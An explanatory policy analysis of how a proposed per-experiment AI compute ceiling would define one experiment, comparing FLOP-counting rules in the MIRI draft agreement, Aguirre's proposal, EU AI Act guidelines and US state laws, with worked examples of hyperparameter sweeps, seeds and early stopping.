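# What counts as one experiment under a per-experiment AI compute ceiling

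## What a per-experiment compute ceiling is and why the unit matters

A per-experiment compute ceiling is a rule that forbids or restricts any single artificial intelligence (AI) research experiment that uses more than a set amount of computation. Like other proposals to control computing power, it is meant to slow AI development. Most of those proposals would limit the training of large finished models, while a per-experiment ceiling would limit the earlier research through which developers learn how to build better models. How much it restricts depends on what counts as one experiment, because research teams usually run dozens or thousands of related computations, and a limit on each one permits far more than the same limit on all of them together.

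### Training, computation and research runs

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In training, a program feeds the model data, measures how wrong its output is, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A training run is one continuous process of this kind. Using the trained model is called inference, and it does not change the parameters.

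FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication, and a run's total FLOP measures how much work it has done. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures how fast hardware can work. Speed is usually compared with that of NVIDIA's H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and an "H100-equivalent" is that much capacity on any chip. At full rated speed, one H100 needs about twelve days to perform 10^21 FLOP, and eight need about a day and a half. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

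Suppose a team thinks it has found a better optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter at each training step. Training one model with it proves very little. The team also needs a comparison model trained with the old optimizer. The results may depend heavily on each optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps), so the team does a sweep, a set of runs that differ only in such settings, to find the best ones. A run also usually starts from random parameter values and takes its data in random order. A number called the seed fixes those random choices, and a different seed can produce a somewhat better or worse model from the same recipe. Repeating the runs with new seeds shows whether the optimizer helps or the first run was lucky. Some teams go on to train several models separately and combine their outputs into an ensemble.

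Many runs also begin where an earlier one ended. Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters from which training can continue. Checkpoints limit the work lost in a crash, but researchers also use them to extend a promising run or adapt an existing model to a new purpose. A model's lineage is all the earlier training it builds on through these checkpoints, and can include training done by several organizations.

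Small tests often fail to settle a question. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites practitioners who report that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, and research showing that the benefit of several important innovations changes with the size of the training run. Developers also train series of small models to predict how a large one will perform. A serious research project therefore tends to consist of many small runs and a few large ones, and a rule-maker has to decide which of them count together as one experiment.

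### Why anyone would cap experiments

A limit on training compute alone becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same capability with less compute. The usual estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If a model needs 10^24 FLOP to train today, an equally capable model would need only 10^22 FLOP after a little over four years at the threefold rate, or after about fourteen months at the sixtyfold rate.

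Progress can also come in jumps. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry about such jumps more than the steady trend because a jump gives regulators little warning. New methods come out of experiments, so anyone who wants a training limit to last has a reason to restrict experiments too.

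Not every plan needs a per-experiment ceiling. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes an option in which governments stop the production of new AI chips worldwide. Under that option, it treats restrictions on algorithmic research as a helpful extension that may be unnecessary even for a delay of decades. The argument for capping experiments is strongest where chips stay plentiful and only their use is controlled.

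Computation is not obviously the right thing to cap. The alternative is to ban research by topic, but topic bans are hard to apply because someone must predict what a line of research will lead to. A FLOP limit avoids that prediction, because an inspector can estimate a run's total before it starts without judging the merits of the idea. The limit is weaker against small experiments, and many important ideas took little compute to develop. Scher cites *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models took around 10^21 FLOP or less. A ceiling would most affect work that has to be confirmed at scale. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much of frontier research that is, and Scher notes that published estimates of how far compute holds research back disagree.

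### The 2025 draft agreement

The proposal by Scher and colleagues is the most useful reference point because it would limit training and research in separate articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that halts progress toward artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

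Article IV of the draft regulates training runs by how many FLOP they use. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. For a run between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24, the developer must report the run before starting it, hand over the training code and data for review, and estimate the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Post-training, meaning further training of a model after its initial training, has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP, which applies in particular to any model that existed before the agreement. The coalition's technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

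The thresholds are low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train and would have been illegal under them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, so the institute prefers to err on the low side. It calls even 10^24 a gamble. The institute would rather limit capabilities directly, but developers can only measure those after training, when it may be too late, so it uses FLOP as a proxy that an authority can set and check in advance.

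The draft also limits hardware, which helps enforce the FLOP limits. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

Article VIII restricts research by subject and contains no FLOP figure. It covers better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body then decides whether each restricted activity may continue under monitoring or must stop. A per-experiment ceiling would apply Article IV's FLOP counting to the research that Article VIII covers. The draft does not do this, and it defines a training run but not an experiment.

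### What other proposals set

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and lists their thresholds. Four set no numbers because they concentrate on how to verify an agreement and leave its limits open. The other four are the MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) and the 2025 proposals of Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. In the table, "regulated" means that the activity needs a license (Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre) or is monitored (Scher and colleagues).

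| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training regulated above (FLOP) | Processing speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Processing speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 | none | 16 H100s, about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 FLOP/s |
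| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The bans on training set thresholds that differ by as much as a factor of a thousand, which suggests how little anyone knows about where danger begins. All of the figures apply to model training or hardware speed, not to research experiments. The same is true of an earlier treaty draft that Miotti co-wrote, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision bans developing AI systems above a threshold.

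Under a limit on training, a regulator can ask how much computation produced the final model, however many runs it took. An experiment produces an answer to a question, and the models trained along the way are often thrown away. With no single model to which all the FLOP belong, a per-experiment ceiling has to define which runs make up the experiment.

Thresholds in existing law differ from a ceiling because developers may legally cross them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the two best-known ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra requirements on its developer. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer who miscounts under such a law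 may miss a filing or make an unnecessary one. Under a ceiling, the count determines whether the research is allowed at all, so definitions good enough for a reporting rule may be too loose for a ban.

No government is known to have adopted a compute ceiling on research by late 2026. On September 29, six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four commitments, listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, cover internal monitoring of models, a team to oversee that monitoring, outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports. All four are voluntary, and none limits computation. In November, the US Treasury Secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No written statement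 from the talks included that agreement, and Trump said he opposed any rules that would "stifle" the technology.

So far, pauses on the largest training runs have only been proposed. In an October opinion piece in Mint, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group argued for ending the production of chips that can train frontier models. They acknowledged that it may be impossible to detect someone evading the rules by training a small model on a single computer, but their plan doesn't depend on catching such cases because it targets runs on hundreds of thousands of chips. A ceiling low enough to restrict research would have to cover much smaller machines.

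### One project, counted several ways

Suppose a team is testing a new optimizer under a hypothetical ceiling of 10^21 FLOP per experiment. It first trains small models with 40 different settings and 3 seeds per setting, which makes 120 runs of 5×10^18 FLOP each, or 6×10^20 in total. It then trains a larger model with the best setting, a main run of 8×10^20 FLOP. The model is still improving when the run ends, so the team continues training from the last checkpoint for another 4×10^20 FLOP. The whole project has used 1.8×10^21 FLOP.

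| What the rule treats as one experiment | Largest experiment (FLOP) | Under a ceiling of 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| Each run by itself | 8×10^20 | passes |
| The sweep as a whole, with the main run and the continuation separate | 8×10^20 | passes |
| The main run with its continuation | 1.2×10^21 | fails |
| The sweep with the main run that relied on it | 1.4×10^21 | fails |
| The whole project | 1.8×10^21 | fails |

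The team did the same work in every row, without hiding anything. A researcher could defend the first row because each run started and stopped separately. A regulator could defend the third just as easily, because if the team had set a longer schedule at the outset, the main run and its continuation would have been a single run of 1.2×10^21 FLOP, over the ceiling however experiments are counted.

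The gap between the counts also grows with the project. Here the whole project uses 2.25 times as much compute as its largest run. If the team had tried 400 settings instead of 40, the sweep would have used 6×10^21 FLOP and the project 7.2×10^21, nine times the largest run, and a per-run rule would still have allowed it. A per-run rule limits how large any one model's training can get, but not the amount of research. A per-project rule does limit the amount of research, but someone has to define where a project begins and ends.

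None of these counts would matter under the MIRI draft. The full 1.8×10^21 FLOP is less than a fifth of the Monitored Threshold, so the team would have no obligations under Article IV, and the legality of the work would depend on whether Article VIII restricts research on optimizers. The hardware would not be monitored either. A server with eight H100s, half the cluster size that the draft leaves unmonitored, could complete the whole project in under three days at its rated speed.

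## Deciding which computation counts towards the limit

The optimizer project came to 1.8×10^21 FLOP, but that total included only successful training runs. A real team would use more, because it would also test its models, some of its runs would crash, and it might use a model to generate artificial training text. A rule-maker has to decide which of this computation counts, and how to measure it, before deciding which runs to add together.

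A drafter could borrow counting rules from the MIRI draft agreement, an appendix by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, and state laws in California and New York.

### Measuring operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain two common ways to estimate a run's FLOP. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chips' rated speed, and the average share of that speed they achieve. In one of the guidelines' examples, a language model used 370,000 hours of H100 time at half the chip's rated speed, or about 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

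The other method estimates the total from the model's design. For a large language model of the usual type, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The project's main run of 8×10^20 FLOP could therefore train a model with 400 million parameters on about 330 billion tokens. Eight H100s running at half speed would finish it in a little over two days.

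These are estimates, and the European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. If a team reports 8×10^20, the true figure could be between 5.6×10^20 and 1.04×10^21, which could put it over a 10^21 ceiling. That tolerance does little harm under the AI Act, but a ban should specify whether the best estimate or the top of the range must stay under the limit. If it is the top, a team could declare at most about 7.7×10^20 under a 10^21 ceiling.

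The two methods can also give different totals. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. This can add up to about a third to the work, and the chips' activity records include the extra work while the design formula does not. With full recomputation, the main run would take almost 1.07×10^21 FLOP, so the choice of method could determine whether the run is legal. The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to this because it makes the count easier to game. They would also count multiplications by zero, which some training methods produce in large numbers, since the chips perform them anyway.

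Then there is the number format. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter formats are faster but less precise. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues calculate two figures, the raw number of operations and the equivalent number at 16 bits, and use the higher one. Their draft rates chips in proportion to bit length. If the same conversion applies to runs, 10^21 operations count as follows:

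| Format used | 16-bit equivalent | Count under the MIRI draft | Count under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2×10^21 | 2×10^21 | 10^21 |
| 16-bit | 10^21 | 10^21 | 10^21 |
| 8-bit | 5×10^20 | 10^21 | 10^21 |

Both rules prevent a team from halving its count by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. They differ at 32 bits, where the MIRI draft doubles the count. This would rarely affect large language models, which developers mostly train in shorter formats. But PyTorch, a widely used research library, uses 32-bit arithmetic by default, so the doubling would put some small academic projects over a ceiling on experiments. I expect many of the researchers would not realize it.

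### What the texts include

Developers usually build a language model in stages. The first and longest is pre-training, which uses a large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the behavior that led to the better attempts more likely.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. That was a reasonable simplification when the later stages used a small part of the total compute. It became harder to defend after OpenAI began releasing its o-series models late that year, because these models owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning when they answer. Scher and colleagues cite the o-series as an early sign that AI progress may come to depend less on large training runs. All the texts compared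 here date from 2025 or 2026 and count later training as well. The old advice would have worked even less well for research, because a team could have done any amount of reinforcement learning on a downloaded model and reported no compute.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. They list pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large searches for good settings if these update parameters. A run counts even if the model turns out badly. Testing a finished model changes no parameters, so it doesn't count, and neither does using a model to write synthetic data (artificial training examples). Safety work isn't automatically exempt, but the coalition's technical body may grant exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, including for runs above the Strict Threshold. An evaluation would need an exception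 only if it involved training, such as fine-tuning a model to find out what a malicious user could make it do.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) sets out a much wider rule based on cause and effect. It defines an output's "compute causal graph" as all the earlier computations that could have changed the output if their results had been different. A model's training compute is everything in its graph, including data preparation. If another AI model supplied some of the data, that model's computation counts too, and so on back until a human has made a significant change to the material. In doubtful cases, the computation counts.

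Aguirre makes an exception for models that developers train and then discard "on the basis of human judgment". The computation used for these trials does not count towards the model the developers keep. By the same logic, it would count if a program compared the results and continued with the best model automatically. The same sweep would then use more of the limit for a team that automates the choice than for a team that reads the charts and chooses.

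The European Commission has two definitions. For most general-purpose models, training compute means only the computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the developer must add up everything that contributed to its capabilities, which includes generating synthetic data unless the data are public. The Commission then lists what developers may leave out:

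- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- the training of separate reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one;
- computation that helps only through lessons that people learn from it, such as exploratory research leading to more efficient training techniques.

Safety training is not exempt, so fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests counts. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

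California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. The law also applies to a developer that has only started such a run, if it intends to exceed the threshold. A ceiling would need a similar provision, since a count made only at the end would come too late to keep the run under the limit.

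The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to repeat California's counting clause word for word. It became law on March 27, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in the US House of Representatives in July, has nearly the same clause, with "substantial" in place of "material". None of these clauses mentions synthetic data, evaluation, failed runs or safety work. Safety fine-tuning presumably counts because it is fine-tuning, while evaluation presumably doesn't because it doesn't modify a model.

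| Computation | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre | European Commission (systemic risk) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Fine-tuning | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | counts | counts | counts, except training separate reward models | counts |
| Generating synthetic data | does not count | counts | counts unless the data are public | no rule |
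| Training a teacher model | a separate run | counts | does not count | no rule |
| Evaluation | counts only if it involves training | counts if the result feeds back automatically | does not count | no rule |
| Failed or discarded runs | count, each as its own run | do not count if a person discarded them | do not count if only people learned from them | no rule |
| Safety work | counts unless the technical body grants an exception | counts if it affects the model | training counts, testing does not | safety fine-tuning counts |

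Some of these entries are inferences. Aguirre has no clause on evaluation or safety work, for example, so the table applies his general definition.

### Generated data and teacher models

The rows on synthetic data and teacher models can change a count severalfold. Generating a token takes one forward pass through the model, while training on it takes a forward and a backward pass, or about three times as much computation. In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the Commission counts the computation for generating all 100. If the same model does both jobs, generating takes 100 units of computation and training takes 30, so a rule that ignores generation would record less than a quarter of the total.

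Reinforcement learning makes the limit harder to enforce. The model generates its attempts during training, so under the MIRI definition the computation used to generate them plausibly counts as part of the run. A team that generated the same attempts beforehand in a separate job could argue that this computation doesn't count.

The rules' counts differ more for distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 5×10^21 FLOP to train, the team uses 10^20 FLOP to generate private text with it, and training the student on that text takes 4×10^20. The student's count is 4×10^20 under the MIRI draft, 5×10^20 under the EU guidelines and 5.5×10^21 under Aguirre's rule. Only Aguirre's rule would put the student over a ceiling of 10^21. The teacher's own training run would also exceed that ceiling, so the difference matters most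 when the teacher is older than the rule or comes from a country that hasn't adopted it.

Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most important loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on the outputs of DeepSeek's more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million training budget for V3 leaves out what R1 cost. They approved of the Commission's draft guidelines because these counted teacher models, but the final version, published in July 2025, dropped that requirement.

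### Seven accounting principles applied to an experiment

Casper and colleagues do not propose a limit. They set out how to count cost and compute under any law that uses them, in seven principles:

1. Count everything the developer spent on the project upstream of the final system.
2. Leave out what others spent on resources that were already openly available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable.
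4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that crossing either one triggers the rule.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

To test them, add two items to the optimizer project. The team's first attempt at the main run crashed after 2×10^20 FLOP and had to start over, and testing the models from the sweep took another 10^20. The total is now 2.1×10^21:

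| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Sweep of 120 small runs | 6×10^20 |
| Tests of the sweep's models | 10^20 |
| Crashed attempt at the main run | 2×10^20 |
| Main run | 8×10^20 |
| Continuation | 4×10^20 |
| Total | 2.1×10^21 |

The first principle would count all of it, because Casper and colleagues include testing in development and oppose leaving out discarded work. But the principle depends on there being a final system. If the team keeps its last model, that model can serve as the final system. If the team only wanted to know whether the optimizer works, there is no final system for the computation to be upstream of. Casper and colleagues call basic research that produces techniques for later models a genuine grey area, and suggest dealing with it through itemized reports. Under a ceiling on experiments, most of what the rule covers would fall in this grey area.

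The second principle would help small teams, who could work on a downloaded model without its original training counting towards their limit. But a developer could exploit this principle by publishing its own half-finished model and then downloading it. Casper and colleagues suggest preventing this by counting the computation behind anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months.

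I would worry most about the safety exemption. Under a ceiling, claiming it could make an otherwise illegal experiment legal, so developers would have a strong reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. Casper and colleagues want developers to justify each exemption in a form that auditors can check. That is difficult for an experiment, because a team often can't tell whether a safety method also makes models more capable until it has run the experiment. The MIRI draft has an authority grant exceptions in advance, which fits a ban better but depends heavily on the authority's judgment.

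Estimates and itemized reports carry over easily. The table above is a rough version of such a report, and an inspector could read it without first deciding which items belong together.

A separate cost threshold would have less effect here than in the laws that Casper and colleagues had in mind. The whole project would take about 1,200 H100-hours at half the rated speed, which would cost a few thousand dollars to rent. A cost limit would mainly affect projects that buy a lot of human-written data, which costs money but uses almost no FLOP. New York's original RAISE Act had a $100 million compute-cost threshold alongside its FLOP threshold, but the final version dropped the cost threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

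Regular updates matter more for a research ceiling than for most thresholds, since better algorithms let researchers learn more from the same amount of compute. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A ceiling that could change this way would need a rule for experiments already under way when the limit drops.

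### Experiments that leave no model behind

Most of these texts count computation towards a model, but an experiment may end without one. The table below applies each text's counting rules to the extended project. The middle column assumes that the team keeps its final model and that the researchers chose the winning settings themselves. The last column assumes that the team later uses its new optimizer to train a different, larger model, and shows how much of the 2.1×10^21 FLOP would count towards that model.

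| Counting rule | Counted for the model the team keeps (FLOP) | Counted towards the later model |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 8×10^20 (largest single run) | none |
| Aguirre | 1.2×10^21 | none |
| European Commission | 1.2×10^21 | none |
| California and New York | 1.2×10^21 | none |
| Casper and colleagues | 2.1×10^21 | unclear |

The 1.2×10^21 figure is the total for the main run and its continuation. If a program had picked the settings, the sweep and its tests would be part of the causal graph under Aguirre's rule, and the count would rise to 1.9×10^21. The European Commission's rule might give the same result, since it excludes only lessons learned by humans. The MIRI figure is based on counting the continuation as a separate run. If it were counted as part of the same process, that figure would also be 1.2×10^21.

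The last column shows the more serious problem for a ceiling on research. Under the four legal and draft texts, none of the computation the project used to discover a better training method counts towards the model that benefits from that method. The project fits the European Commission's exclusion of exploratory research almost exactly.

Research exemptions widen the gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release, so a team that deleted its models would have no computation to count. MultiState reports that the RAISE Act exempts academic research. These exemptions make sense in laws about products, but a ceiling that copied them would exempt much of the activity it was supposed to limit.

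A drafter would do better to start from the MIRI definition, which is based on what the chips did, regardless of what happens to the model. It needs the Commission's rule on private synthetic data and a clause that counts any computation the team used to answer the question under study. That clause reverses the Commission's exclusion of lessons learned by humans. All 2.1×10^21 FLOP in the example would then count, before any exceptions.

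Two exceptions seem worth considering, one for crashes and one for tests. Counting a crashed run penalizes the team for a hardware fault, but excluding every run that a team calls failed would invite abuse, because a run that stops early can still be informative. The rule could exclude a crashed run if the records show a fault and the team repeats the same run unchanged. If tests count, a team close to the ceiling has a reason to test less, which will make its results less reliable. Tests are less than 5% of the total in this project, so exempting them would allow little extra compute.

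A general exemption for testing would exempt some research entirely, because some studies consist only of tests. A team might study whether a finished model solves harder problems when it reasons for longer, or when it writes a thousand answers and a program picks the best. Such a study can use as much computation as a training run without changing any parameters, yet none of that computation would count under the MIRI draft, the EU guidelines or the state laws. Aguirre measures the computation behind a model's outputs but limits only its speed. His limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 H100s at full speed, is far more than such a study would need. Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation making much better use of inference could undermine their agreement. A research ceiling that covers only training would leave the search for such an innovation unrestricted. A drafter who shares their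 concern would therefore have to cap the exemption for tests at some share of an experiment's total computation.

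## Counting hyperparameter sweeps, seeds and ensembles

A research team can spend most of its compute on small runs, so it matters a great deal whether a rule adds them up. Suppose a team looks for the best settings for a new training method by trying 64 combinations, training a model with five different seeds for each. That makes 320 runs, or trials. At 10^19 FLOP per trial, each trial uses only 1% of the hypothetical ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, but the whole sweep uses 3.2×10^21 FLOP, more than three times the ceiling.

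Trials of this size are realistic. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train language models when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. The largest single model in their main comparison had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 200 million tokens of text eight times over, which takes about 1.3×10^19 FLOP.

### How researchers search for settings

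Researchers call settings such as the learning rate hyperparameters, to distinguish them from the parameters that training adjusts. The simplest way to choose them is a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each. The 64 combinations could come from four learning rates, four batch sizes (the number of examples processed at each step) and four strengths of weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large. A fourth hyperparameter with four values would raise the number of combinations to 256 and the total compute to 1.28×10^22 FLOP.

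Random search picks each combination at random from ranges the team sets. The team can stop at 64 trials regardless of the number of hyperparameters, and those trials test 64 different learning rates, while the grid tests only four. This helps when one or two hyperparameters matter much more than the rest and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

Random search also has limits. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, tuned hyperparameters separately for 13 types of component in a language model at Apple. Many combinations made training unstable. Unless the researchers set the ranges carefully by hand, either every random trial failed or the ranges missed the best settings. They instead used a search that samples close to the best settings found so far. Each round depends on the results of the last, so it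 is harder to argue that the trials are separate experiments than it would be for a grid, where the trials are independent and four companies could each run a quarter of them.

Early stopping saves compute by ending weak trials before they finish. In one common version, the team trains every model for a short time, keeps the best quarter of the settings, trains those for longer, and repeats. Here is the sweep of 64 settings and 5 seeds done this way, with each surviving trial continuing from where it paused:

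| Settings still in the search | Trials | Trained up to | FLOP added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 320 | 1/16 of full length | 2×10^20 |
| 16 | 80 | 1/4 of full length | 1.5×10^20 |
| 4 | 20 | full length | 1.5×10^20 |
| Total | | | 5×10^20 |

The total falls by 84%, from more than three times the ceiling to half of it. The team still tries all 64 settings but may discard the best one, because the settings that do best early do not always do best at the end. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested 4,842 learning-rate schedules, or plans for lowering the learning rate during training, to find the best one at each of five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run, so a search that kept only the early leaders would have missed the schedule that was best at the end.

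In population-based training, many trials run in parallel. At intervals, the weakest trials replace their weights (parameters) with copies of the strongest trials' weights and continue with slightly different settings. With 64 trials of 10^19 FLOP each, the whole population would use 6.4×10^20 FLOP. The winning model's weights would result from only 10^19 FLOP of training, but that training might have taken place across many of the trials, so counting each trial separately makes little sense.

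### Carrying results from small runs to large ones

Developers avoid running sweeps at full size. Grid search often takes too much compute to be practical as models grow, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026). A developer can instead search on a small model and use formulas to convert the best settings for the large one. In the scheme that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, a network four times as wide gets a quarter of the learning rate for most of its weights. Training the same model for 16 times as many steps cuts the rate by another factor of four, because the best rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps.

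The Apple team searched on a model with 50 million parameters and 1.6 billion tokens, or about 4.8×10^17 FLOP per trial. A ceiling of 10^21 FLOP on the whole sweep would allow about 2,000 such trials. The team then used the best settings, without more tuning, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. That run took about 420 times as much compute as one trial (about 600 times in one of their figures). The larger model reached the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, roughly 30% faster than a model with the best uniform settings. The speedup was 2.3-fold at the small size, so much of the gain did not carry over. The team tested only one kind of model on one dataset.

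*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) directly tests this shortcut. At each larger width, the researchers ran a full grid and also a single run with settings converted from the smallest width. Suppose training the target model takes 10^21 FLOP and one small trial takes 10^19. Trying all 64 settings once at the target size would take 6.4×10^22 FLOP, while trying them once at the small size and then training a single large model would take 1.64×10^21.

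To predict how larger models would perform, Kim and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 200 million tokens. They then fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to the results:

loss = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of parameters in billions. The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the formula predicts that no model trained this way will get below a loss of 3.43.

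That formula depended on a careful sweep. With the usual weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, which suggested that larger models had stopped helping. The team then tuned the weight decay, making it about 30 times stronger than usual for the largest models, and every increase in size improved the result. A team without enough compute for the sweep might have drawn the wrong conclusion about large models.

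A ceiling on single runs does not restrict any of this work. If settings carry over across the same 420-fold range at larger sizes, a team could use trials of 10^21 FLOP to find good settings for a run of about 4×10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft would require approval for that run, but not for any of the trials if each one counted separately.

### How development compares with the final run

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published figures when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares those figures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. It also includes an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

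| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

These companies spent between four and ten times as much on total development as on the final runs. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models, so these figures do not show how much went to sweeps alone.

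These figures also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them, so a dollar of experiments probably buys fewer FLOP. The ratio of experiments to final runs is therefore likely to be smaller in FLOP than in dollars. The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of the estimated training cost comes from one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the training share would be about 12%, though that is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

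Even so, a limit that applied only to final runs would leave out most of what these companies spent on compute for research and development.

### Three ways to count a sweep

A drafter could count each trial separately, count the whole sweep as one experiment, or count trials only if their results select or feed another model. The table applies the three rules to the sweep of 64 settings and 5 seeds, both in full and with early stopping. In two rows, the team then uses the winning settings for a main run of 8×10^20 FLOP. Each cell gives the compute of the largest experiment under that rule and compares it with a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP.

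| What the team does | Each trial counts separately | The whole sweep counts as one | Trials count only if they select or feed another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sweep, no main run | 10^19, passes | 3.2×10^21, fails | 0, passes |
| Full sweep, then main run | 8×10^20, passes | 3.2×10^21, fails | 4×10^21, fails |
| Early stopping, no main run | 10^19, passes | 5×10^20, passes | 0, passes |
| Early stopping, then main run | 8×10^20, passes | 8×10^20, passes | 1.3×10^21, fails |

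Counting each trial separately is the easiest rule to apply, since an inspector needs only the total compute for one run. But, as with the optimizer project, it puts no limit on the size of a sweep.

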